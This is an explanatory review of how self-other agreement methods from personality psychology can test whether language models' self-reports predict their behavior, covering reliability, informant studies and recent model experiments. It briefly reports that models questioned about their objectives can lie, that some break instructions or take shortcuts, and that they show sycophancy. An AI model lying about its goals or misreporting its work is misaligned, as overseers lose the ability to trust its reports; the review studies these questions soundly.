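# Checking AI self-reports with the methods of self-other agreement research

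## What do self-other agreement studies compare, and what is a model self-report?

Self-other agreement research is a branch of personality psychology. Researchers ask people to describe themselves, ask others to describe the same people, and measure how closely the two accounts match. Many also record what the people actually do. The aim is to learn how well people know their own characters and how far psychologists can trust questionnaires. The same questions now arise about large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models readily describe themselves as careful, honest or concise, and researchers have begun to test such descriptions with methods from the human studies.

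Those studies mostly concern traits, which are lasting tendencies to think, feel or act in a certain way in more than one situation. Psychologists usually group traits into the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). In *An Other Perspective on Personality*, which pools 263 samples of people rated by others, Connelly and Ones (2010) note that the same five factors have emerged across questionnaires, ages, languages and cultures. These factors include narrower traits, such as sociability within extraversion.

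### Three sources of evidence

Psychologists can't observe traits directly, so they infer them from clues. *Personality Data*, a chapter of David Funder's W. W. Norton textbook, sorts these clues into self-reports, informants' reports, observations of behavior, and life outcomes such as success at work. Self-other studies mainly use the first three, which are also the ones with clear counterparts for a model.

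In a self-report, the target (the person being described) responds to items such as "I usually dominate the discussions I have with others" with a yes or no or a number on a scale. Targets have been present in every situation of their lives and have access to thoughts and intentions that nobody else can observe. But people shade their answers in their own favor or withhold information. They can also overlook what is most constant about themselves, which Funder calls the fish-and-water effect because fish presumably do not notice that they are wet.

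An informant is someone who knows the target, such as a friend or spouse, and rates the target on the same items the target answers. Informants have seen the target's real conduct and can interpret it in context. But most know the target in only one part of life, and none can directly observe the target's thoughts and feelings. Some studies use strangers who have watched a few minutes of videotape. The term "observer" covers both informants and these strangers.

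Behavior samples are records of acts. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) had participants wear a small audio recorder for four days of ordinary life, then estimated how often each person did things like talk, laugh or argue. Such records look objective, but they take a lot of work to collect, and even an exact count may not make clear what an act meant.

### When is a rating accurate?

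No instrument can measure a person's traits directly, so psychologists test the accuracy of an observer's rating in three indirect ways. They check whether it matches other observers' ratings (consensus), whether it matches the target's self-report (self-other agreement), and whether it predicts what the target does.

*How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* points out that if two judges disagree about a person, at least one of them is wrong. Accuracy therefore requires some agreement, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, another chapter of Funder's textbook, describes an experiment in which judges watched a target on videotape for between 5 and 30 minutes. The judges agreed with one another about as well after 5 minutes (a correlation of .24) as after 30 (.26), while their agreement with the targets' self-descriptions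 rose from .21 to .27. Funder's explanation is that judges start from stereotypes. Two people who both believe that anyone in glasses is studious will agree about a stranger in glasses, and may both be mistaken. The rise in self-other agreement was small, and the targets' opinions of themselves can also be wrong. Still, self-other agreement rose while consensus among the judges barely changed, so one cannot be used as a substitute for the other.

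Self-other agreement has a similar weakness. People try to persuade others to see them as they see themselves, so a person and a close friend can agree on a description that neither has checked against the person's behavior. Two language models might agree on an unchecked description because both learned from similar text what an AI assistant is supposed to be like.

Predicting behavior avoids this circle, provided that the criterion, the measure against which the rating is checked, comes from neither party. Vazire and Mehl point out that if the criterion is the target's own diary, the self-report has an advantage, because the same person's answering habits affect both. They also require a representative sample of behavior, since an hour in a laboratory may reveal little about an ordinary week. An independent criterion was hard to get for people until researchers could record daily life,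 but for models it takes almost no effort, because a computer can log every output. A representative sample is harder to get for models, because they receive far more kinds of request than any test contains. Because each test can mislead, Funder advises gathering as many criteria as possible, and *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* adopts this advice.

### Correlation, reliability and the correction for unreliability

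Nearly all the results in this field are correlations. To compute one, a researcher takes two scores for each target, say a self-report x and an observer's rating y, and measures how far the two depart from their averages together (the covariance). Dividing by the two standard deviations puts the result on a scale from −1 to +1:

r = cov(x, y) / (sx × sy)

A correlation of +1 means the two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Values in between are easy to misjudge. In Funder's textbook example of r = .30 among 200 people, others give a high rating to 65 of the 100 who rate themselves high on a trait and to 35 of the 100 who rate themselves low.

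A correlation does not measure whether self-reports are too high or too low on average. If every model overstated its honesty by two points on a seven-point scale, r would stay the same, so studies need a separate measure of bias. In *Strangers to Themselves*, for instance, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) report both the correlation and the average signed difference between the rates that models predict for themselves and the rates measured in tests.

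Measurement error is a further complication. The Personality Project's *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* explains it with students who give their ages but first flip a coin, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every single answer is wrong, yet each student's average over ten rounds comes close to the truth. In this model an observed score is a true score plus random error, and the variance of observed scores is the sum of the two variances. Reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

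rxx = true-score variance / observed-score variance

A researcher cannot see true scores, and so estimates reliability from repetition, for example by correlating two equivalent versions of a test.

Random errors in x and y are unrelated to each other, so they leave the covariance alone. They do enlarge both standard deviations, which sit in the denominator of r. The observed correlation therefore comes out smaller than the true one, by a factor of √(rxx × ryy). Charles Spearman published the remedy in 1904, which is to divide by that factor:

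corrected r = r / √(rxx × ryy)

Suppose that self-reports of caution correlate .30 with observed caution, and that the questionnaire has a reliability of .80 but the behavioral measure only .50, because it rests on few observations. Correcting for unreliability means dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. That square root is about .63, so the corrected correlation is about .47. With measures this noisy, even a perfect relation between self-report and behavior would produce an observed correlation of only about .63.

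*Standard Formulation*, a page on the psychologist David Kenny's website, calls the corrected figure a forecast of the correlation that infinitely long measures would give. The forecast is only as accurate as the numbers that go into it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers with human ratings of their outputs. Correction raised the correlation for verbosity from .40 to .71, but the 95% confidence interval around the original .40 ran from −.18 to .70. For guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, the correlation went from −.14 to −.18. The correction magnifies chance error along with any real correlation, and it cannot turn a correlation near zero into a strong one.

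High reliability doesn't rule out systematic error. A model that gave the same flattering answer thirty times would have nearly perfect reliability, even if the answer were false.

### What counts as a model self-report?

A model self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own traits, typical behavior or inner states. Researchers have studied several kinds, which differ in what would make the answer true.

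Questionnaire answers come closest to the human practice. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave models a standard Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-control. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits peculiar to models, such as adding unsolicited disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. He put each item to each model 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Because models choose their words partly at random, a single answer is a noisy sample, so the average over the runs serves as the model's score.

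Forecasts are more exact than a statement like "I tend to be cautious," which has no definite truth value until somebody decides how much caution counts. A forecast of 20% does have one. Blandfort and Pawar described a situation to a model, such as a user disputing a correct answer to an exam question, and asked how often the model would give way. They then compared the reply with how often it did.

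A model can also explain a particular answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes these explanations from reports of a model's general properties, because an explanation is a claim about causes. If a model attributes its answer to a hint in the prompt, an experimenter can remove the hint and see whether the answer changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more general test, in which a second model predicts how the first will answer altered versions of a question, with and without the first model's explanation. The difference in accuracy is the "simulatability gain". For example, if the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain would be 10 percentage points.

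Reports of inner states are the hardest to check. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a report's accuracy from its grounding. A model may correctly call itself a transformer (the usual type of network for language models) because its training included that sentence, without inspecting its own workings. To test for grounding, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a chosen concept into a running network and checked whether the model's reports reflected it. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a similar definition of introspection, which requires that the state cause the report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for evidence in the network's structure. In its restricted setting, models that faithfully reported their learned preferences used more similar internal pathways for deciding and reporting than unfaithful models did.

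Observers' ratings are of little use for checking this last kind of report, because a rater who reads a model's outputs cannot see its internal states, much as a friend cannot see a private worry. The methods of self-other research apply most directly to questionnaire answers and forecasts.

Developers have practical reasons to want to know which self-reports to believe. Behavioral tests cover only a small fraction of the settings in which people use a model, as Blandfort and Pawar observe, and long tasks in which a model works with tools take a lot of resources to set up. Asking the model takes little effort. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut, and lists monitoring, better training and greater trust in outputs as benefits. Developers have also questioned models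 directly about their objectives. According to Li, Phuong and Tan's *Spilling the Beans* (2026), the main weakness of that approach is that models can lie. A model may also be sincere, in whatever sense applies to it, but mistaken.

### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

"Self-reports correlate with behavior" can mean at least three different things, depending on what varies in the data.

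The correlation can be computed across targets, with one self-report score and one behavior score per model. It then shows whether, for example, models with higher self-reported caution also behave more cautiously. Contreras computed this correlation over 25 models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) similarly compares 25 models' self-report scores with their behavior in scenarios built from the same statements. Most human studies also correlate across targets, but they can recruit hundreds of people, while a model study has a few dozen targets at most, many of them from the same developers.

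The correlation may instead run across situations within one target. Blandfort and Pawar correlated a single model's forecasts with its measured rates across the situations in a test. A high correlation means that the forecasts identify the situations where the model is more likely to err. This doesn't imply that they are accurate about how the model compares with others, or vice versa. Suppose model A forecasts that it will refuse 10% of borderline medical questions and 30% of borderline chemistry questions, but actually refuses 30% and 10%. Model B forecasts 50% and 70%, but actually refuses 70% and 50%. With equal numbers of questions on each topic, both overall forecasts are exactly right, at 20% for A and 60% for B. A comparison across models would therefore show perfect agreement, even though each model's forecasts put its two topics in the wrong order.

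The closest measure in studies of people is the profile correlation, which is calculated across one person's traits rather than across situations. It measures how accurately a rater has ordered those traits from most to least pronounced. Connelly and Ones warn that profile correlations and correlations across people are not interchangeable, and they left profile correlations out of their analysis.

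Finally, researchers may compute the correlation across different settings of one model. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are), the random seed and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). They then tested whether self-reports and behavior shifted together, using about 54 paired observations per model for each comparison. Han and colleagues had earlier fitted their statistical models to the same kind of variation. With this method, a model that behaved identically and described itself correctly under every setting would show no correlation, because nothing would vary.

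The difference matters when researchers compare a model's result with a human one. Kocielnik and colleagues compare their correlations within single models with a human correlation of about .47 between intention and behavior. The human figure mainly reflects differences between people, since those who intend more than others to do something tend to do it more. The model figure describes how one system's statements and behavior change together when someone adjusts its settings. Even if the two figures were equal, the model might not know itself as well as a person does.

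## How well do people know themselves, compared with people who know them?

Most people assume that they know their own habits better than anyone else does. Vazire and Mehl measured the strength of this assumption before testing it. They asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, about 25 everyday behaviors, such as reading, arguing and talking on the phone. The residents rated how accurately people can judge how much they do each one themselves, and how accurately they can judge it in others they know well. They rated self-judgments as clearly more accurate for every behavior except laughing, and the average gap was about one standard deviation. Many psychologists have relied on the same assumption. In 2003, 70% of the personality-assessment studies in the *Journal of Research in Personality* used only self-reports.

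Vazire and Mehl compared people's ratings of their own behavior, and ratings by their close friends and relatives, with recordings of daily life. The friends and relatives were as accurate as the people themselves, but neither group was very accurate. Human self-reports are therefore a fairly modest benchmark for language models, since people describe their own behavior only roughly even after a lifetime of observing it.

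### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire traces the project to a paper by the psychologist Willem Hofstee, who argued that informants' reports should be even better than self-reports. Vazire was surprised by how little research had tested this, and the existing studies gave conflicting answers.

In laboratory studies, other people usually predicted a person's behavior better than the person did. Kolar, Funder and Colvin (1996) compared personality ratings with observers' codings of participants' behavior. According to Vazire and Mehl, informants' ratings correlated .44 with the codings on average, and self-ratings .28. Levesque and Kenny (1993) found that even strangers, after brief exposure to a person, predicted that person's extraverted behavior better than the person did (.65 against .39).

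Studies of daily life found the opposite. Shrauger and colleagues (1996) asked participants and people close to them to predict events in the participants' lives, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat. Six months later the participants reported what had happened, and their own predictions were more accurate. But the same person supplied both the prediction and the report of the outcome. If two people miss equally many appointments but only one thinks of themselves as forgetful, that person may predict more missed appointments and also remember more of them. The prediction and the report would then agree even though the prediction was wrong.

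Every earlier study of daily behavior measured that behavior by self-report, so nobody could tell whether people were better judges of their own ordinary lives than people who knew them, or whether the measure had favored them. Laboratory studies avoided this problem but did not sample ordinary behavior.

### Four days of recorded life

Vazire and Mehl recruited 80 undergraduates to get an independent record of daily life, and 79 finished the study. On the first day, the students rated how much they did each of the 25 behaviors compared with the average person, from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). Each student also named three people who knew them well, if possible a close friend, a parent and a romantic partner. These informants answered the same questions online, and the researchers promised them that the student would never see their answers. About three quarters of the informants (182)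 replied, and the researchers averaged the informants' ratings for each student.

The students then wore a pocket-sized recorder, with a microphone on the collar, during their waking hours from Friday afternoon to Tuesday night. It recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the wearer could not tell when. Each student produced about 300 usable recordings on average. The students could delete any recording, but they deleted fewer than 0.01% of them.

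Ten research assistants listened to the recordings and noted where the student was, what the student was doing, who else was there, and signs of mood such as laughing. A student's score for a behavior was the percentage of recordings in which it occurred. The researchers merged two items (time alone and time with others) and dropped four that the recordings could not measure, which left 20 behaviors. They dropped reading, for instance, because the assistants could not agree on when someone was reading, and sleeping because the students took the recorder off for bed.

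Self-ratings and pooled informant ratings both correlated .26 with the recordings, averaged over the 20 behaviors. Pooling helps informants because the separate errors of several raters partly cancel, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a single friend for each student and still found an average correlation of .23.

By the method of Funder's textbook example, a correlation of .26 means that about 63 of every 100 students who rate themselves high on a behavior are high on it, compared with 37 of every 100 who rate themselves low. Four days is a short sample of behavior, which lowers the correlations for both kinds of rater. If a study found a correlation of .26 between models' self-reports and an equally limited record of their behavior, the models' self-reports would be as accurate as these students'.

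The averages conceal large differences between behaviors, as these correlations with the recordings show:

| Behavior | Self | Pooled informants | One friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | .55 | .39 | .36 |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 | .26 |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 | .32 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 | .09 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 | .26 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 | .22 |
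| Time outdoors | .11 | .05 | .10 |
| Average of all 20 | .26 | .26 | .23 |

The students were more accurate than their informants about how much they argued, but less accurate about how much they attended class and talked one-on-one. Those were the only statistically significant differences among the 20 behaviors, and chance would produce about one on average. The result for arguing is especially fragile, because arguments turned up in only 0.2% of the recordings, or less than one recording per student.

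The evidence is better that each side knew something the other did not. The researchers predicted each behavior from one set of ratings, then added the other set and measured the change in explained variance, the share of the differences between students that the ratings account for. It rose by .04 on average, whichever set was added second. That gain is substantial, because a correlation of .26 corresponds to explained variance of only about .07. Asking both a person and their friends is therefore a better way to predict what the person will do than asking only one side.

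One objection is that the recordings favored the informants, since informants and coders both judge from outside. Vazire and Mehl reply that the coders classified short clips of sound, while informants drew on a long history of impressions, much as people do when they rate themselves. This reply is reasonable, but a recorder picks up only what is audible, so the students' knowledge of their own thoughts could not count in their favor. Other parts of the design helped the students. They had rated themselves just before the recording began and could have acted to match their ratings. Many of the informants were relatives or hometown friends, who knew the student mainly outside college.

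### How closely do self-reports and informants' ratings agree?

In the same study, self-ratings correlated .38 on average with informants' ratings, so the two agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the recordings. This is probably partly because the recordings were short. A person and their friends may also share an impression that doesn't quite fit the person's behavior.

Most of the evidence on agreement concerns broad traits, and Connelly and Ones brought it together in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. By the abstract's count, its 263 samples cover 44,178 targets. Because an average of several informants agrees with the target better than one informant does, they adjusted every result to the level of a single rater. The correlations between self-reports and one observer's ratings, before any correction for unreliability, were:

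| Trait | Family | Friend | Roommate or housemate | Work colleague | Casual acquaintance | Stranger | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .48 | .40 | .38 | .24 | .34 | .22 | .41 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .38 | .38 | .18 | .24 | .13 | .37 |
| Emotional stability | .43 | .33 | .32 | .14 | .17 | .08 | .34 |
| Openness | .43 | .37 | .35 | .20 | .11 | .12 | .34 |
| Agreeableness | .37 | .29 | .26 | .23 | .17 | .09 | .29 |

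Self-ratings and observer ratings agreed most on extraversion, the trait most visible in behavior, but agreement depended more on how the observer knew the person than on the trait. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the quirks of individual raters. Connelly and Ones estimate that self-reports, corrected for their own instability, would correlate between .71 and .82 with the pooled ratings of an unlimited number of observers.

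Connelly and Ones conclude that intimacy matters more than the amount of contact, because people tell a spouse or a close friend about worries and ideas that they would keep from a colleague. Colleagues see each other on most working days, yet for emotional stability and conscientiousness they agreed with self-reports only slightly more than strangers did. Length of acquaintance does not explain the differences between columns either. Parents had typically known the person they rated for about 18 years and friends for a little over three, but the parents' correlations were within .04 of the friends' on every trait. Spouses agreed with self-reports more than either group did, with correlations from .40 to .50.

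Findings on roommates complicate this explanation. Roommates' ratings of conscientiousness correlated .44 with self-reports, compared with .24 for people who shared a house or dormitory but not a room. This could still reflect intimacy, since roommates are often friends, but Kurtz and Sherker (2003) followed roommates who began as strangers. After two weeks, agreement was modest on every trait except conscientiousness, and by week 15 it had reached the level found among friends or family. Agreement did not depend on relationship quality, so seeing someone in private may be enough to increase it, even without closeness.

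An earlier meta-analysis, *The convergent validity between self and observer ratings of personality* (Connolly, Kavanagh and Viswesvaran, 2007), found the same order with between a quarter and half as many samples. Close relatives agreed with self-reports more than peers did, and strangers agreed least.

More recent studies broadly fit these estimates, but the figures for colleagues may be too low. In *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* (2022), self-reports correlated .53 with colleagues' ratings for extraversion and .38 for agreeableness, well above the .24 and .23 in the table. The pooled colleague figures come from only 6 to 11 samples per trait, compared with 35 to 69 for friends, so a single study counts for more here than it normally would against a meta-analysis.

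People close to someone can even judge a feeling with some agreement with that person's self-report. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* (2022) reports correlations between .42 and .55 for most loneliness scales when people rated themselves and their partners rated them on the same scale. Correcting one of the scales for unreliability raised its correlation to .68. Partners presumably know about the loneliness partly because the lonely person has told them, and to that extent their ratings are not an independent check on the self-report.

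### Do people flatter themselves?

These correlations cannot show whether people overrate themselves on average, which psychologists call self-enhancement. To test for it, Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly (2019), in *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, compared the average self-report with the average informant report on each Big Five trait, using 152 samples with 33,033 people. The two differed by an average of .038 standard deviations, which is negligible. Only strangers' ratings differed moderately from self-reports, and the researchers suggest that people are critical of those they do not know.

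*Self-perception and reality usually line up*, a University of Toronto news article about this research, goes too far in presenting the finding as strong support for the accuracy of self-reports. A group's average can be exactly right even when every self-report in it is wrong, for example if half the members overrate themselves by one point and the other half underrate themselves by one point.

Even when self-ratings and friends' ratings have equal averages, both may also be too flattering. Vazire and Mehl's study used a scale on which 4 meant the average person. Students rated themselves 5.41 for laughing, and their informants rated them 5.24. For arguing, the ratings were 3.16 and 3.39. The students may really laugh more and argue less than most people, but more likely both groups rated them too favorably.

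The evidence suggests that people do not see themselves much more favorably than their friends do, contrary to a common belief. Sometimes friends have the more favorable view. In *The Influence of Actual Appraisals of Peers on the Self-Appraisals* (2021), a study of Chinese late adolescents, peers gave the targets higher scores than the targets gave themselves on every Big Five trait except agreeableness.

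### Who better predicts grades and job performance?

Informants most clearly outperform self-reports in predicting success at school and work. Connelly and Ones found that one observer's rating of a student's conscientiousness correlated .41 with academic achievement, after correction for unreliability in the grades. In two meta-analyses of self-reports, the equivalent correlations were .25 and .18. For job performance, an observer's rating of conscientiousness correlated .29 and a self-rating .20. The gap was wider for openness (.22 for an observer's rating and .04 for a self-rating), and there was no gap for extraversion (.11 for both).

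Self-ratings also added little to predictions from observers' ratings. For conscientiousness, combining the two raised the correlation with job performance only from .29 to .31. A separate meta-analysis, *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits* (Oh, Wang and Mount, 2011), likewise found that observers' ratings improved on predictions from self-reports of the same trait, while self-reports did not meaningfully improve on predictions from observers' ratings. The recordings of daily life had not shown this imbalance.

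The size of the advantage is uncertain. The self-report figures come from other meta-analyses of different people. For conscientiousness and job performance, Connelly and Ones compared observers' ratings of 1,190 targets with self-ratings from 48,100. The observers had mostly known the targets at school or at work, the same settings in which the targets' success was measured. It is somewhat reassuring that in a study by Hülsheger and Connelly (2010), ratings by friends from outside the workplace also predicted job performance considerably better than self-reports did, though the study had only 97 targets.

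The choice of criterion may matter more. Studies often measure job performance by asking someone at work to rate it, so the criterion is itself an observer's opinion. Connelly and Ones left out cases in which one supervisor had rated both personality and performance, but two colleagues can still share a view of a third. A similar problem may have affected the results for extraversion and grades, where observers' ratings correlated .35 with grades and self-ratings close to zero. The highest correlations came from school principals, references and interviewers, and a principal may well describe a hard-working student as energetic and outgoing. Correlations for friends and classmates were much lower, and some were negative.

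### Do others know you better than you know yourself?

Popular accounts often say that acquaintances know people better than people know themselves. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a chapter of Funder's W. W. Norton textbook, gives a careful version of this claim, granting that people know their own emotions best. For overt behavior, it relies on the study by Kolar, Funder and Colvin, in which acquaintances predicted what people did in the laboratory better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison.

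The results from daily life are less one-sided, as the tie at .26 shows. This may be because laboratory sessions bring out sociable behavior, such as assertiveness and talkativeness, which acquaintances often see. The recorder also captured people alone with the television on, and self-ratings predicted that behavior at least as well as acquaintances' ratings did. The textbook's claim that people judge their own emotions better than others do is also uncertain. Spain and colleagues (2000) found that self-ratings predicted emotions in daily life better than informants' ratings did, but the emotions were self-reported, which favored the self-ratings.

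Some medical outcomes avoid both problems, because neither the patient nor an observer supplies the criterion. Vazire and Mehl cite a study of heart failure in which spouses' confidence in the patients predicted survival over the next four years, even after the researchers accounted for the patients' own confidence. In another study, the severity of calcium deposits in patients' coronary arteries was related to their spouses' ratings of their hostility but not to their own ratings. So a spouse can know more than the person does about particular outcomes, but the evidence doesn't support the general claim that others know your behavior better than you do.

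### Who took part, and who chose the informants?

The best test of accuracy in daily life had only 79 targets, so a correlation of .26 for any single behavior has a 95% confidence interval from about .04 to .45. The study can show that self-ratings and informant ratings are roughly equal in accuracy on average, but it can't reliably show which is more accurate for most individual behaviors. It also covers simple acts such as laughing and commuting. Vazire and Mehl acknowledge that actions like helping others or showing respect may often be more important to predict, and these are harder to identify from half a minute of sound.

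The targets chose their own informants, who are probably fond of them and have probably heard their side of things. This probably raises agreement, and it means we don't know how accurate less friendly observers would be. Ratings from "best friends" agreed with self-reports no more closely than ratings from friends in general. Connelly and Ones suggest this may be because people turn to their closest friends however the researchers phrase the request.

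Nearly three quarters of the recorded students were 18 years old, and people may come to know themselves better with age. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* reviews research consistent with this. In a sample of 10,000 people, self-other agreement was higher at older ages, and a study of 1,630 older adults found strong agreement across three rounds of ratings about six and a half years apart. However, older people's spouses and friends have also had longer to get to know them, so the higher agreement could just as easily come from informants knowing them better as from better self-knowledge.

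## Do models' answers about themselves predict what they do?

Students' ratings of their own everyday behavior correlated only .26 with recordings of it. In studies from 2025 and 2026, language models' questionnaire answers mostly predicted their behavior less well than that. How far they fell short depended a great deal on what the researchers asked and on whether the model could still see its answers when it acted.

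### Steady answers, few of the expected links

An answer that changes every time someone asks the question cannot predict much, so Han and colleagues first checked whether models' self-reports were stable. They compared six models trained only to continue text with the same models after post-training, which turns them into assistants. Each model answered every questionnaire item 27 times, under varying prompts and temperatures. Post-training reduced the variability of Big Five scores by 40% and of self-control scores by 45%. It also made the answers more flattering to the models. Openness scores were about 1.5 standard deviations higher after post-training, agreeableness scores were half a standard deviation higher, and neuroticism scores were one standard deviation lower.

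The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models four tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some brought gains and others losses. Turning over more cards meant taking more risk.
- In a word-association test, it paired names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad", which measures stereotyping.
- In the honesty task, it answered factual questions, stated its confidence, and stated it again on reviewing the answer. This gave two measures: how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and how well the two statements of confidence matched each other.
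- The last task measured sycophancy, the tendency to give way to someone else's opinion. The model judged a moral dilemma, saw a user disagree, and judged it again.

Research on people predicts the direction of the link between most pairs of trait and task. For instance, people with more self-control should take fewer risks, and more agreeable people should be more sycophantic. In the models, only about 24% of the pairs showed a statistically significant link, and only 52% of those links ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. When Han and colleagues counted every link, significant or not, some large models matched the human direction more often, with GPT-4o at 68% and Qwen3 235B at 82%. Only the Qwen model was reliably above chance.

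Adding a persona, a short character description, to the prompt changed models' self-reports far more than their behavior. An agreeable persona raised self-reported agreeableness so much that the score alone was enough to identify the persona, with standardized coefficients between 3.6 and 4.4 depending on the wording. The coefficients for sycophantic behavior ranged from −0.05 to 0.32.

These results don't show that the self-reports were false. A model that describes itself as outgoing and then turns over few cards departs from a human pattern, but it doesn't contradict its self-report, because the inventory has no items about cards. The analysis also relied on variation among each model's 27 settings, so the stable answers that make the questionnaire look trustworthy also make this test harder to pass.

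### Turning questionnaire statements into advice

A fairer test would measure the behavior the questionnaire describes. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* builds its behavioral test from the questionnaire. Its researchers collected 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote them to describe how a model gives advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a statement that the model recommends doing so. They dropped statements that could not be rewritten this way, such as one about sweating when anxious, and kept 155.

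A language model then turned each statement into 16 dilemmas that a user might bring to an assistant, each with one action that fits the statement and one that opposes it. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three people vetted every dilemma, leaving 2,262, and ten other people chose the action they preferred. The 25 models answered each dilemma 20 times in their own words. An LLM judge, a language model used to rate another model's outputs, recorded which action each answer recommended.

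All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the seven-point impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. On all four traits, ranking the models by self-report often gave a different order from ranking them by behavior. The researchers also checked whether each model gave more fitting advice on the statements it agreed with more strongly. The relationship was inconsistent, and negative for several traits.

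A model's behavior can differ from its self-report even when the self-report is accurate. A model may truthfully report that it recommends considering the other person's perspective, and still advise against it when that person's view is harmful. Almost anyone would make the same exception, so such a dilemma is a poor test of the model's general tendency. The study's main comparison therefore uses only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. With all the dilemmas included, self-reports and behavior were even less closely related.

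The result for impulsiveness is weaker evidence against the self-ratings than it seems, because the middle of the rating scale need not correspond to choosing the impulsive option in 50% of the dilemmas. The researchers asked for dilemmas in which both actions were plausible, then selected the ones that divided people. A model that usually advises against haste might still favor the quick option in 55% of these dilemmas. The self-ratings' failure to rank the models correctly is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on where either scale has its middle. The models also had to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. Without that instruction they often endorsed both, so the test measures the advice they give to a user who insists on a choice.

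### People and models with the same questionnaire

The people who judged those dilemmas did not rate themselves, so nobody knows whether their choices would have matched their own answers any better. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave both people and models a questionnaire and a behavioral test. The questionnaire was a standard 40-item measure of ten values, including security, benevolence and power. For the behavioral test, the researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write an action expressing each value. They arranged these actions into 15,000 questions, each with four options that expressed different values. Ten models and 55 Americans took the test. The Americans each answered a little over a hundred of the questions, and 47 of them passed the attention checks.

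Stated and enacted values correlated at .41 in people and .32 in models. When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the action that best expressed a named value, the models did so 89% of the time. The lower correlation in models was therefore not due to an inability to identify which actions express a value.

These two correlations are very uncertain, however. They appear to rest on only ten pairs per group, the average stated and enacted scores for each of the ten values. With ten pairs, a correlation of .41 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.30 to .83, and .32 has one from about −.39 to .79. The data cannot show that people match their stated values better than models do, or that either group matches them at all. Like profile correlations, these correlations measure only whether a group acts most on the values it endorses most, not whether someone who cares more about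 security than other people do chooses the secure option more often.

The choices may not even measure the chooser's values well. Averaged over each group, people's choices correlated .99 with the models' choices, and any two models correlated .99 or higher. One explanation is that some options are simply better advice. If the action written to express power is usually worse advice than the one written to express benevolence, sensible people and models will avoid it whatever they value. And if all ten models choose nearly alike, a self-report has little difference between models to predict. Individual people varied much more, but some of that variation was noise, since participants gave the same answer only 69% of the time when a question was repeated with its options reordered.

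### Does the question match the behavior?

Psychologists would have expected some of these tests to find only weak correlations. In people, broad traits rarely correlate more than about .20 with specific behaviors, as Kocielnik and colleagues note in their review of the evidence. Behavior also depends on the situation, so a cautious person may bet boldly in a game with no real stakes. If a model's Big Five score fails to predict how many cards it turns over, the choice of questionnaire may be to blame.

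The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein proposed that a question predicts behavior best when the two match in target, action, context and time, a rule known as the principle of compatibility. "I see myself as someone who is cautious" specifies none of the four. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast it with an item about intending to flip cards carefully when making risky decisions in this card game, which specifies nearly all of them. The correlation of about .47 between people's intentions and their behavior comes from questions this specific. Broad questions are still useful under the principle, but they need to be compared with an equally broad measure of behavior that covers many acts in many situations.

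By this standard, the Big Five inventory was a poor match for the card game. The advice study had a closer match because its statements and dilemmas both concerned giving advice, but the statements did not specify a situation. Forecasts of a model's own behavior in a described situation come closest to a full match. Even then, a match does not guarantee that self-reports will predict behavior, since the students who wore recorders had rated the same behaviors that the researchers counted.

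Researchers can also start by looking for tasks that reflect broad traits in people. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, wrote short scenarios for narrow parts of the Big Five, such as anxiety or sociability. They kept a scenario only if people's behavior in it correlated significantly with their self-reports. After three rounds of testing, they had 11 scenarios, with correlations from .21 to .54. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because each scenario had to reach significance in a sample of only 47 or 94 people.

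Yang and colleagues compared models with people by putting self-reports and behavior on the same five-point scale, squaring the difference for each Big Five trait and averaging the results. The gap for people was 0.445. Among the Qwen3 models, it grew with size, from 0.234 at 8 billion parameters to 0.849 at 32 billion and 1.541 at 235 billion, although the versions may also differ in training. The smallest model, at 1.7 billion, had a gap of 0.189, well below the human one. This is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the model's self-reports and behavior both stayed near the middle of the scale, which left little room for them to differ.

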